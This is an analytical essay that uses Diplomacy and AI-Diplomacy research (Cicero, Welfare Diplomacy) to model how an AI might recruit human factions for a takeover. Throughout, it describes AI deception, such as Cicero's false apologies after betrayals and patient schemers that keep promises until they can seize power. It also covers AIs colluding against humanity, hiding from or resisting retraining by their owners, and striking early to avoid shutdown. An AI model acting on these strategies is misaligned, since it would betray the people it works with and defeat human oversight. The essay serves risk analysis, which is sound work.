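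Mukobi and colleagues had language models play all seven powers in the full game for ten game years, with five games in each condition. Players took far fewer centres from one another in this version than in the standard game. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, earned the most welfare, though several weaker models did no better than a program that chose orders at random. In the five games the researchers read closely, copies of GPT-4 occupied neutral centres, disbanded most or all of their units and never proposed an alliance against anyone. In the standard game, the same model planned joint attacks on third players and described its invasions as defensive. As England, it decided to "play along with Germany for now" while preparing a surprise attack.

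The payoffs may not explain all of this change. *DSGBench* (2025), a later set of tests that includes Welfare Diplomacy, tells the model that its points represent investment in its citizens' welfare. GPT-4's messages in 2023 used similar language, and a model trained to be agreeable may respond to this wording as well as to the scoring. Mukobi and colleagues also consulted experienced Diplomacy players, none of whom had yet played the variant. They expected steadier alliances and more agreements to disarm, but also an early build-up of forces and betrayals near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make peace early and keep it.

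Talking seems to help more when everyone can gain. In the standard game, Wongkamjan and colleagues found little or no benefit when copies of Cicero could exchange messages. In Welfare Diplomacy, Mukobi and colleagues found that players did worse without messages and tended to do better with more rounds of them. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026) also reports higher welfare in four-year games when seven copies of Google's Gemma 4 could send meaningful messages than when they sent random ones or none. The other models differ from Cicero in many ways, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that standard Diplomacy may understate how useful conversation is to an AI that has something to offer everyone.

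The peaceful players were very easy to exploit, and a single exploiter was enough to profit. Mukobi and colleagues added a player that behaved like GPT-4 until the others had ten or fewer units in total, or until three years had passed. It then switched to a program trained for conquest in standard Diplomacy. Once it held more than ten centres, or only two years remained, it disarmed and collected points.

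In one game the exploiter, playing Germany, captured an English home centre and built three new units. France, with one unit left, wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped Germany would keep its commitment to peace. In another game, Turkey lost every centre and concluded that disbanding its army had maximised its points. Mukobi and colleagues called the models "dovish and credulous". Newer models would probably notice such an obvious attack, but the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* warns that better reasoning alone does not prevent exploitation or conflict among AI agents.

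When players could prosper in peace, they stopped looking for partners in conquest, so an AI that needed one group of humans to fight another would find fewer volunteers. The exploiter, however, needed the other players only to stay disarmed and keep believing in the peace, and they did. An AI that offered real benefits to everyone might likewise get most of what it wanted from people who never thought of themselves as its allies.

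### Moves that nobody has listed

A unit in Diplomacy can stay where it is, move, support another unit or, if it is a fleet, carry an army across the sea. Because the rules are complete, Bakhtin and colleagues could have a program play against itself to learn how much each board position was worth, and Cicero used those estimates to plan. Nobody can write a complete set of rules for world politics, so an AI could not rehearse a takeover in this way. Cicero's skill at planning is therefore weaker evidence about the real case than its record makes it seem.

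On the other hand, an AI might find a move that nobody had foreseen. Patel put a version of this worry to Shulman, saying that a strong chess program will beat you even though you can't say how, and that if you could, you would be as good as the program. Shulman answered that we can still describe the general methods. We may not know which software flaw an AI would exploit, or the DNA sequence of a pathogen it would design, but we know that it could hack computers, control robots and bargain with human groups, and we can ask how well each would work. It could also steal cryptocurrency and hire people who didn't know whom they were working for. Some of these moves would make it easier to recruit allies, and others would make allies less necessary because the AI could steal or hire what it needed.

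Humans also have moves that the game lacks. Cicero's opponents could attack its armies but could not switch it off. Salib and Goldstein count shutdown, retraining and total control among the ways humans can attack an AI, and point out that its owner has a legal right to modify or destroy it. If the AI resisted, governments would almost certainly help the owner. People can also pass new laws, such as a ban on supplying computers to an AI that has escaped its owner's control. But changing the law takes time and resources, and Salib and Goldstein doubt that a coordinated change would come when it was needed. A ban would therefore be more useful if it already existed when the AI made its offer.

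These moves also make an AI a risky partner. A Diplomacy player may betray an ally, but nobody can directly alter what that player wants between turns. Someone might do this to an AI by retraining it. A faction counting on ten years of technology from an AI would have to consider that the AI's owner might retrain it next month, and that it might then no longer want to keep a promise it had meant to keep.

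That advantage would last only while the controls worked. In Shulman's scenario, the controls have already failed, and people keep receiving reassuring reports. People could still destroy the servers, but they would first have to realise that something was wrong. The freedom to act outside a fixed list seems to favour humanity until the AI gains control of its own servers, and to favour the AI after that.

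### Factions that want different things

Every Diplomacy player wants 18 centres, and everyone knows it, so each ally is also a rival. Real factions have more varied aims. A company may want profit, a separatist movement one region, and a government to stay in office. An AI could satisfy some of these wants without giving up anything it values, and the partnership would not have to end in a fight over who wins. Players in *Cooperate to Compete* had different secret objectives, but still only one of them could win.

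A faction that already has most of what it wants is harder to tempt. Mukobi and colleagues considered a version of Diplomacy that ends after a fixed number of turns and scores each player by, for example, the square root of their number of centres. A player with five centres would gain 0.21 points by taking a sixth but lose 0.24 by dropping to four, so a fight with even odds would not be worth starting. They expected players under such a rule to take the neutral centres and then mostly leave one another alone. A prosperous and secure government is in a similar position when an AI seeking allies offers it a chance to gain more.

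Desperate factions would reason differently. If a movement regards anything less than 15% of the world as failure, its present 10% is worth nothing to it, and it should accept the AI's offer even if it thinks the promise is almost certainly false. Few movements are so extreme, but an AI that can choose whom to approach does not need the average faction to accept. This favours the AI, although factions with little to lose often cannot contribute much. A movement that controls no territory, for example, cannot easily host a server farm.

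The AI's goals matter in the same way. If it wanted only a fixed amount of computing power, it might be able to buy that honestly and would have little reason to risk a war for more. An AI with unlimited wants could still gain from a takeover after any bargain.

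## How does an AI's starting position differ from a Diplomacy player's?

Diplomacy players start almost equal, each with three or four units, a home territory and six possible partners. An AI seeking human allies might start with millions of copies of itself and technology nobody else has. But it would have no territory or army and would run on hardware other people own.

### Copies and speed

Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, argued in 2022 that AIs would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be so many. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky supposed that a human-level system might arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10³⁰ operations, and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run a single copy for

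10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

It could instead run 300 million copies for one year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so there might soon be billions of them. Karnofsky compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

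Numbers alone would not stop people from switching off the AIs' servers, so Karnofsky argues that the AIs could recruit human allies. The AIs could offer people money or inventions to rent property and run servers there. Because the sites would officially belong to humans, the authorities would struggle to find them. The AIs could then use these sites to recruit more people and develop weapons. Karnofsky assumes that the AIs would work together against humanity, but leaves open whether they would.

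His figure no longer looks far-fetched. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, though these workers could do only the tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a later estimate, made by Jason Li in October 2026, that the memory shipped for AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Li's figures cover hardware with many owners, and an AI could use only the part it controlled. But Epoch AI found in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year.

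The copies could also think faster than people. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes how AIs with goals their makers did not intend could take over. Its *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6% of its computing power. At that speed, an AI could do twelve and a half hours of thinking in Diplomacy's fifteen-minute negotiation period. The people it talked to would still read and reply at their own pace, so the extra speed would mostly help it prepare.

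Extra copies of an AI help only if they can divide the work and combine the results. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because some steps have to wait for others. Recruitment seems easier to divide, since a conversation with one faction need not wait for a conversation with another. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that ChatGPT produced about 4 billion messages a day, enough for 40 million conversations of a hundred messages each. Copies can also share their records, so each could know what the others had promised.

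However, copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If one government's negotiators found a flaw in an AI's offer, the offers to every other government would probably have the same flaw.

### Dependence on people and their hardware

No Diplomacy player can eliminate another on the first turn, but an AI could lose everything before it offered anyone an alliance. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If these companies knew that an AI was trying to take over, they could cut off most of the hardware it might run on. But if the AI deceived them or took control of their systems, it would have most of the world's AI hardware without persuading a single government.

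An AI can be harder to eliminate than a Diplomacy player, who is out of the game after losing every unit and supply centre. Shulman told Patel that training constantly creates and destroys copies, so a trained AI may not care much whether any particular copy survives. It could accept terrible losses if some copies remained and had the equipment to rebuild an industrial economy. That equipment would be enormous with today's technology, and a compact version would require technology that the AI had yet to develop.

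An army would also take time to build. Denain and Rivière point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that robots are physical objects, so nobody can copy them as easily as software. Until there are enough robots, people have to mine the materials, run the chip factories and repair the power stations. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. In January 2026 she thought AIs might become self-sufficient within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

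In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave AI less than a 10% chance of no longer needing humans within twenty years. He argued that robots' hands are still poor and that robots wear out too quickly to replace people cheaply. He had also seen sidewalk delivery robots that seemed about to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't. Cotra thinks robots' brains limit them more than their bodies do, and that their brains are improving fast. Lee also doubted that AIs would have chip workers' unwritten knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine running. Cotra replied that companies could profit by training AIs on this work, and that AIs could also learn it by trial and error.

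The number of people an AI still needs matters more for recruitment than the date when it needs none. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs running takes tens of millions of people. If that fell to thousands or hundreds, a few people helping the AI willingly or under threat could make a takeover much easier. Lee doubts that thousands would ever be enough, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world and people would have to be on site to do them, for example at a mine in Chile.

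If Lee is right, no small state or armed movement could sustain a large AI population alone. But miners and technicians already support AI in return for wages, without joining anyone's side, and they could keep working through a takeover they hadn't noticed. Cotra accepts that AIs might take over and stay in control while still relying on people for physical work. Dependence on human labour would therefore protect humanity best if people knew what was happening and could afford to stop working.

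An AI also lacks legal standing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine US state legislatures that have introduced or passed bills denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, and newer bills would stop AIs from owning property or holding corporate office. A Diplomacy player owns its armies, whereas an AI in these states would need a human to own its servers. That person could keep the servers and any money, and the AI could hardly sue. But putting the servers in a human's name would also conceal the AI, as in Karnofsky's argument.

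### How many allies would it need?

Diplomacy players can't improve an ally's army, only add their own support to it. An AI might make an ally much more powerful, which is why Shulman thinks it could succeed with few allies. Patel objected that the Taliban and the Vietcong had beaten the United States with far worse weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed target, but faced legal and moral limits in fighting insurgents. He said an AI without those limits could use the cameras and microphones in billions of phones to find rebels. This answer assumes that the AI already controls the territory, so it does more to explain how an AI could keep power than how it could win power with only a few allies.

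An AI could also approach more possible partners than a Diplomacy player can. Suppose that each faction refuses with probability 0.9 and that their decisions are independent. If the AI approaches n factions, the chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This gives the AI a 47% chance of finding an ally among six factions and an 88% chance among twenty. The refusal rate is invented, but the calculation shows how even a poor offer can succeed if enough factions hear it. The table also shows how the AI's chances change if it needs more than one ally.

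| Allies needed | Six factions | Twenty factions | Twenty factions, with a possible warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 47% | 88% | 49% |
| At least two | 11% | 61% | 47% |
| At least three | 2% | 32% | 40% |

Shulman's point about stronger allies matters a lot here. If the AI could make one ally as useful as three, its chance of getting enough help from twenty independent factions would rise from 32% to 88%.

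Real factions talk to one another, so their decisions would not be independent. The last column is based on an assumed 50% chance that a warning reaches all twenty factions before any of them accepts, in which case they all refuse. Without a warning, each refuses with probability 0.8, so the average refusal rate is still 90%. The AI's chance of finding at least one ally falls to 49% and could not exceed 50% however many factions the AI approached.

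The same dependence can help an AI that needs several allies. Its chance of getting three rises from 32% to 40%, because the factions that hear no warning are all easier to persuade. Shulman's argument about rivals suggests that acceptances might also cluster because states have more to fear from refusing the deal once a neighbour has taken it.

Approaching more factions also makes a warning more likely. If one in five of those who refuse reports the offer, the chance of at least one report is 70% with six approaches and 98% with twenty. An AI with many copies could make all its offers at once, so some factions might accept before they heard a warning, but it then couldn't improve its offer after the first refusals.

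The twenty factions would also differ in how useful they were. Every partner in Diplomacy starts with at least three units, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes AI development as concentrated in a handful of countries, with the United States and China far ahead. If only two of the twenty factions had enough chips and industry to shelter the AI, the chance that at least one of them accepted would be 19%, compared with 88% for finding any ally at all. Even 19% may be too high, since factions that already have so much have less reason to gamble. A small faction could still rent servers or buy equipment for the AI, but the AI would have to turn that help into something much larger.

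### Would other AIs take its side?

A human group might also find an ally among the AIs. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argued in a July 2025 essay that humanity would have better defences than the AI 2027 scenario assumes. He reasoned that if the strongest AI could cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fit buildings with sensors and air filters to protect people from an engineered disease. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on LessWrong with comments, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

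Kokotajlo doubted that any friendly AI would be close enough to the leader to help. Abram Demski added that if all the best AIs belonged to one coalition, they could build the defences badly or not at all. Having hundreds of AI companies might not prevent this, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data. Lukas Finnveden thought that several AIs with unintended goals would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they won.

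Tom Davidson asked why AIs would side with each other rather than with some human group. A single AI that defected to the humans could expose all the rest. He also thought people might be able to offer better terms, because they have legal institutions they are committed to upholding. AIs plotting a takeover would be lying and breaking the law, so they would have less reason to trust one another. Davidson compared them to revolutionaries who turn on each other after winning.

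Another commenter, GideonF, imagined three AIs that might each get a third of all the resources humanity could ever reach in space if they won together. One of them might do better by helping humans defeat the other two in return for 80%. If it cared only about its average share, it should take the human deal if its chance of getting the 80% was at least 42% of its chance of getting a third through the plot (33.3 / 80 is about 0.42). If humans offered only 10%, its chance of getting that share would have to be more than three times its chance of getting a third through the plot.

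Finnveden put the chance that people would credibly offer such large shares at less than half, even if doing so could prevent a takeover. Davidson replied that a small share might be enough for an AI that gained little from having more, and that a few people could make the offer without all of humanity agreeing. Finnveden granted that such an AI might settle for a large bitcoin wallet, but he thought a few individuals would struggle to give an AI lasting legal rights without a government's backing. State laws that deny AIs personhood would make this harder still, because they keep AIs from using the legal institutions that Davidson counted as humanity's advantage.

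The AIs might also need less trust in each other than Davidson supposed. Finnveden expected them to make sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, instead of relying on promises. Davidson conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to make useful deals, and that humans might not. Humans therefore seem to have their best chance early on, before AIs can reliably make such deals and while people still control most of the hardware. Shulman also considered AIs that were bad at coordinating, and warned that conflict between them could be destructive for everyone involved.

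An AI that offered to help a government against other AIs might be sincere, or it might be recruiting the government for its own takeover. Finnveden argued that once AIs were capable enough, people would probably be unable to tell which ones were on their side. Davidson hoped for evidence that humans could understand, such as records of an AI trying to copy itself out of its owner's control. An AI that expected people to look for such evidence could choose a plot too complicated for an informer to explain, though Davidson noted that this would limit its options.

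## Does a longer time span help the AI or its possible allies?

An AI that plotted against its owners might have to hide the plot for months or years, whereas Cicero had to keep other players' trust for two hours at most. Its online league used five-minute turns to keep games that short. The website also hid usernames during play, so players couldn't recognise an opponent who had betrayed them in an earlier game.

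Cicero's 82 opponents filled 240 seats over the 40 games, so each person met Cicero about three times on average without knowing it. Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game message suggesting that a player thought Cicero was a computer. One player voiced a suspicion about one of Cicero's accounts after a game, but the other players in the league did not realize it was a computer.

A longer game would have given Cicero more chances to make mistakes. It sent about 132 messages per game. In tests, its filters caught 83% of nonsensical messages and 65% of those that contradicted its plan. Some bad messages therefore got through, and its makers suspected that time pressure helped hide them. A language model also tends to imitate its own earlier messages, so one incoherent message makes another more likely.

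If one message in a thousand gives an AI away, the chance of at least one such message is 12% over 132 messages and 86% over 2,000. Current models rarely write nonsense, but an AI that deceived several partners for a year would still have to keep its stories consistent.

### An excuse that works once

One of Cicero's more effective tricks depended on this setting. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who worked on the program, described it in *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026). When Cicero had decided to betray a partner, or do something that would clearly annoy them, it stopped messaging that player. On the next turn it would often apologise, claiming it hadn't seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Players often accepted this as an understandable mistake and kept working with Cicero, which by then held a much better position.

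The trick seems to have arisen by accident. Cicero's messages had to match its plan, and its filter blocked any that would warn a player of an attack, so Cicero could have nothing left to send before a betrayal. Zijlstra presumes the apology came from the human games in the training data, where people often say such things after a silence. Cicero planned its messages only for the current turn, so it was not planning the apology when it fell silent.

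According to Zijlstra, the apology worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it several times on the same player. This is one expert's recollection, with no count of how often players believed the excuse, but Cicero's published design would lead us to expect the silences.

A trick that works only once on each victim is more useful to a player who meets many victims. Cicero could try the excuse on six opponents in each game, and because the website hid usernames, it could try it on the same people again in the next. An AI that dealt with a thousand factions could use the excuse on all of them if they never told each other about it. If they did, the second faction to hear it might already recognise it.

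The excuse of having missed a message would work less well in slower dealings. Anyone can miss a message for five minutes, but few people would believe an AI that answers within a second had overlooked one for a week. A long-standing partner might also notice that the AI tended to go quiet before it did harm. Longer dealings usually make this kind of deception harder, but a takeover is an exception, because a deception that gave an AI irreversible power would have to work only once.

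### When does cooperation last?

The theory of repeated games explains why the same player might be honest for years and then cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs divided by a thousand, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

Now suppose that the players meet repeatedly, and that each will cooperate until the other betrays and then never again. Let w be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. It combines the chance that there will be a next round with how much the player cares about the future. Cooperating in every round is worth

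3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3 / (1 − w)

Betraying now is worth 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w / (1 − w)

Cooperation is at least as good as betrayal if 3 ≥ 5(1 − w) + w, which means w ≥ 0.5. A betrayer gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later round, and at w = 0.5 the weighted losses equal the gain. This threshold is low. If w reflects only the chance of meeting again, a player who expects two rounds on average, counting the present one, has enough reason to cooperate.

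The bar rises if the victim is slow to notice the betrayal or quick to forgive it.

| How the victim responds to betrayal | Weight needed for cooperation to last |
|---|---|
| Notices after one round and never cooperates again | 0.50 |
| Notices after one round and forgives after two rounds of mutual betrayal | 0.62 |
| Notices after one round and forgives after one round of mutual betrayal | 1.00, so betrayal pays at any lower weight |
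| Notices after four rounds and never cooperates again | 0.84 |
| Notices after twelve rounds and never cooperates again | 0.94 |

If each round is a month, the last row describes a faction that checks on its AI partner once a year. Honesty would be the better choice for the AI only if it expected their dealings to last at least about 18 months.

Language models can keep cooperating over several rounds, at least with each other. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play this dilemma and three related games for ten rounds. Without messages, the models switched between their two possible moves 63.8% of the time. When each player could send a non-binding, one-sentence message before every round, switching fell to 18.9%. The share of rounds in which both players cooperated rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending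 on the game.

This is only modest evidence of trust. Without messages, two of the four models changed their move in more than 90% of rounds, often in step with each other. Players who simply repaid each other's last move would not do this. Talking may therefore have helped partly by making play steadier.

Repeated dealings can also teach a program to exploit its partner. *AI Finds A Way* describes experiments in which programs that learned independently kept betraying each other in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. When programs took account of how their moves would affect the other player's learning, they discovered tit-for-tat, cooperating first and betraying only in response to betrayal. In later work, programs discovered a form of extortion, in which one player responds to the other's moves so that the victim does best by cooperating but the extortioner takes most of the gains. A faction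 that depended on an AI for years could end up in the victim's position even if the AI never broke a promise.

### A betrayal that nobody can punish

These calculations all assume that there may be a next round. If both players know that the tenth round is the last, neither can punish the other for betraying in it, so both betray. What they do in the ninth round then can't affect the tenth, so they betray in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every round back to the first. Lorè and colleagues did not tell their models how many rounds there would be, so the models could not reason back from a known last round.

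Real players may not reason back that far, but they expect trouble near the end. Experienced players said so when Mukobi and colleagues asked them about Welfare Diplomacy.

A successful takeover would be like the last round of a repeated game for the people who lost power, since they could no longer punish anyone. In standard Diplomacy, taking the 18th supply centre ends the game, so the allies who helped the winner can't retaliate. But they can count the centres on the board and see the win coming. An AI could choose when to take over without telling anyone, so its human allies might not get a similar warning.

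Its record of honesty would then be weak evidence about that final move. Suppose a faction thinks that an AI is equally likely to be honest, an impatient cheat that breaks one promise in ten, or a patient schemer that keeps every promise until it can take over. After the AI has kept 20 promises, the chance that it is an impatient cheat has fallen from 33% to 6%, while the chances that it is honest and that it is a patient schemer have each risen to 47%. However many more promises it keeps, the faction's confidence that it is honest can never rise above 50%, because a patient schemer would keep them too. Its record would be more informative if the AI had passed up a real chance to seize power, since a patient schemer would have taken it.

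An AI might still have reason to treat its allies well after winning if other powerful AIs remained and were deciding whether to trust it. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, an essay on LessWrong, makes this argument from the conquest of Mexico, which Shulman also used as an example. According to the essay, the Spanish gave their local allies substantial long-term benefits, and AIs might likewise keep promises to humans to gain a reputation for treating friends fairly. The epidemics that came with the Spanish weaken this example, because they killed allies and enemies alike. An AI could also benefit from a reputation for inflicting terrible harm on anyone who opposed it.

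### What each side can do with more time

More time lets people check an AI's promises. A government could test one medicine from the AI before paying for the next, and ask other governments whether they had received the same offer. It could also divide a large deal into small instalments, so that the AI would gain little by cheating on any one of them and could lose the rest.

Persuasion also fades with time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation loses most of its effect on people's opinions within months, so an AI that won over an official in one conversation would probably have to keep talking to that official. Each further conversation would give the official's colleagues another chance to notice.

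A patient AI can use the same months to earn trust. Zijlstra, an expert player, once played Austria in a game without messages against the program Diplodocus, which played Italy. Diplodocus moved into an Austrian home centre early on, which players would often treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Zijlstra's units in ways that served no tactical purpose, and Zijlstra took this as an offer to work together. Once Zijlstra had begun cooperating and left Austria a little exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. It had won Zijlstra's cooperation in only part of one game. An AI with several years could give its partners help that they really valued.

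An AI could also become hard to do without. A ministry that had relied on one for five years might no longer employ the people who used to do the work. The ministry would then be badly hurt by cutting the AI off, so it would be tempted to forgive a broken promise quickly, and such a short punishment would do little to deter the AI. Over the same period, better robots might reduce the AI's need for people.

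A long time span helps humanity if people keep checking the AI and keep their alternatives to it, but helps the AI if people get used to it. The second seems more likely, because few organisations keep paying for a backup they haven't needed for years.

### An AI that cannot afford to wait

Waiting helps an AI only if it expects to last. *Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what a scheming AI would risk by waiting. Further training might change its goals. Its developers might apply new safety methods, or abandon the model because a better one had appeared or the board had fired the chief executive. An AI that cared only about its present goals would regard any of these as a disaster.

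An AI that may be replaced also has less reason to cooperate honestly. If it sees a 60% chance that its owner will replace it before the next round, it gives that round a weight of at most 0.4, which is below the threshold of 0.5.

An AI might not be able to escape this problem by improving itself. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that an improved AI would threaten the original just as an AI smarter than humans would threaten humans. Salib concludes that self-improvement is much less likely than people now assume, and that this should lower estimates of existential risk from AI. But if an AI refused to build its successor, its owner might still build one.

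The forum post suggests that an AI would compare how fast its chance of success was growing with how fast its goals were likely to change. Suppose a takeover attempt would have a 5% chance of succeeding today, 20% in a year, 40% in two years and 50% in three. The AI's overall chance of success at each date is that figure multiplied by the chance that it is still running with the same goals.

| Yearly risk of replacement or retraining | Strike now | After one year | After two years | After three years |
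|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 32% | 36% |
| 30% | 5% | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| 80% | 5% | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |

If the yearly risk is 10%, the AI does best to wait three years, but at 80% it does best to strike at once, even though the attempt would fail 19 times out of 20. These figures are invented, but they show why the first attempt at takeover might come from an AI too weak to succeed. The post argues that this AI might still be worse than people at many mental tasks and have many of the flaws of current language models.

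However, replacing AIs frequently would also produce more AIs that might try, so it would not make people safe. If ten successive AIs each made an independent attempt with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%.

Rivals can put an AI under the same pressure. According to the LessWrong essay on Cortés, the Aztecs had no realistic chance against a determined European campaign in the long run, but they could have defeated Cortés himself. He attacked despite that risk because he wanted to be the one who conquered them. A group of AIs might similarly attack before it was ready, to seize data centres before another group did, and people might be able to defeat it.

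Human allies would matter most in such a case, since an AI that could have won alone in five years might need help to win now. Having allies might also lead it to attack sooner. The essay warns that an AI unsure of victory might torture people to make others submit, which an overwhelmingly strong AI would not need to do. The argument assumes that several AIs with different goals are competing and that none suddenly leaps far ahead.

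An AI might not strike early, for several reasons. It might learn to steer its own training so that its goals survive, which researchers call gradient hacking. It might also accept a successor whose goals were close enough to its own. One commenter on the forum post thought AIs were very unlikely to have fixed goals, and so unlikely to rebel for fear of losing them.

Another commenter argued that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would try other things before a risky takeover. It could trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values, and its writings might still influence people after its owner deleted it. In the example above, an AI that could get a tenth of what it wanted by trading would do better to trade than to attempt a takeover with a 5% chance of getting everything.

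Commenters also disagreed about how carefully an early AI would make this choice. One expected that some AIs would try to break out too early and others would wait too long, whatever the best strategy was. Another thought that any AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would be fairly rational. The first commenter replied that an AI might reason well about the world but badly about its own values and future versions.

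If an early attempt failed, it would at least warn people, though they might draw the wrong lesson. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, gives the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a devastating biological weapon. AI companies might respond that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

An AI that demands an answer from a faction this week may expect its owner to replace it next month. If so, its plan may be weak, and it may not be around to reward anyone. It would also have had little time to earn trust or make itself needed. These are good reasons to refuse, but the faction would have to recognise them quickly, with as little chance to check the AI's story as Cicero's opponents had in their five-minute turns.

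## What do the two sides know about each other?

A faction can check an AI's story only against what it knows about the AI. In Diplomacy, all the players can see the board and know what every rival wants. Only private conversations and the orders for the coming turn are secret.

Most deception in the game depends on those two secrets. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), a paper on detecting deception in Diplomacy, points out that players must plot against others in secret, and that a deception works only if the victim doesn't notice it. But the public facts limit how much a liar can hide. In the rulebook's sample turn, the Turkish player could count the units around Rumania and work out what Austria's help was worth. The player could also see that Austria had an army and a fleet close enough to take Bulgaria, and was uncertain only about what Austria would choose to do.

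A faction would have to guess much more about an AI, while the AI might have to guess less about the faction.

| | Diplomacy players | What a faction knows about an AI | What an AI knows about a faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is involved | Seven powers, one player each | Perhaps not even that it is an AI, or that several contacts are the same AI | Usually names, careers and past decisions |
| Aims | Everyone wants supply centres | What the AI says, and how it has behaved | Public statements, and private ones if it can hack or is asked for advice |
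| Strength | Every unit is on the board | Little about its copies, hardware or inventions | Much about armies and industry, less about secret weapons |
| Private talks and next moves | Hidden | Hidden, unless someone can inspect the AI | Hidden, unless it can hack or is asked for advice |

The most serious gap in the human faction's knowledge is probably what the AI wants. A Diplomacy player can estimate from the board whether an ally would gain by switching sides, but the faction can't make that estimate without knowing the AI's aims, so it has little basis for judging whether the AI will keep a promise. The faction also wouldn't know how strong the AI was, and uncertainty about strength can lead to conflict even when nobody lies.

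### When players didn't know about the AI

Diplomacy players normally take for granted that the other players are people. In 2022, Cicero's opponents played on a website that told its users it took part in AI research, but nobody told them when a game included an AI. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for withholding this. The researchers wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a human, and they expected that players who knew about it would try to find it and then favour or shun it.

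In an experiment before the 2022 trial of Cicero, some players said they had tried to work out which power was controlled by a program that played without messages, so that they could attack it. They often failed because moves alone gave them too little information. After the 2022 trial, the researchers told all the participants about Cicero and asked for permission to publish their conversations with it.

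Since almost nobody suspected that Cicero was an AI, anonymity probably raised its score, though nobody has measured by how much. The 2022 result is better evidence about an AI that poses as a human group, like the crime syndicate Patel imagined, than about one that openly offers its technology to a government.

Passing as human would also be harder in most real dealings. Cicero's opponents expected only short typed messages from each other. A company that rents out a server farm may want to meet its customer and see a bank account, and a government would ask for much more. An AI could hire people to meet these demands, but any of them might become curious or tell others.

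People can also ask whether they are talking to an AI. In June 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked, in text and speech across five languages. Brown and colleagues mention another safeguard, rules that require bots to identify themselves in business or politics. Both are useful against AIs that companies deploy openly, but an AI that was already hiding from its owner would have no reason to answer truthfully or obey such a rule.

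### When players knew

In the 2024 games, everyone knew that some opponents were computers but not which ones. Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the players to guess, and scored their guesses with a measure called the F-score. It combines precision (P), the share of a player's accusations that were right, with recall (R), the share of the computers that the player found:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose four of a player's six opponents are Cicero. The player identifies three opponents as Cicero and is right about two. Precision is 67%, recall is 50% and F is 0.57, where 1 is a perfect score.

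People's average score for identifying Cicero rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 by the end of the game. Those playing against Cicero for the first time reached 0.77, and those who had played against it before did better. Wongkamjan and colleagues concluded that people can identify Cicero reliably, though not perfectly.

The rise in score from 0.58 to 0.81 could mean that players learned to tell Cicero from people, or that they came to suspect almost everyone. A human player in these games had about four Ciceros among six opponents. If the score measures how well players found Cicero, tossing a coin for each opponent would give about 0.57, and calling all six Cicero would give about 0.8. The players themselves were unsure. In 42 survey responses, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs and 33% disagreed.

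Better evidence is that players lied to Cicero more often than to human opponents, according to their own labels of every message they sent as true, false or neutral.

| | To Cicero | To other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages people sent | 5,151 | 2,276 |
| Messages they marked as lies | 273 | 45 |
| Lies as a share of all messages people sent | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Lies as a share of messages to that kind of player | 5.3% | 2.0% |

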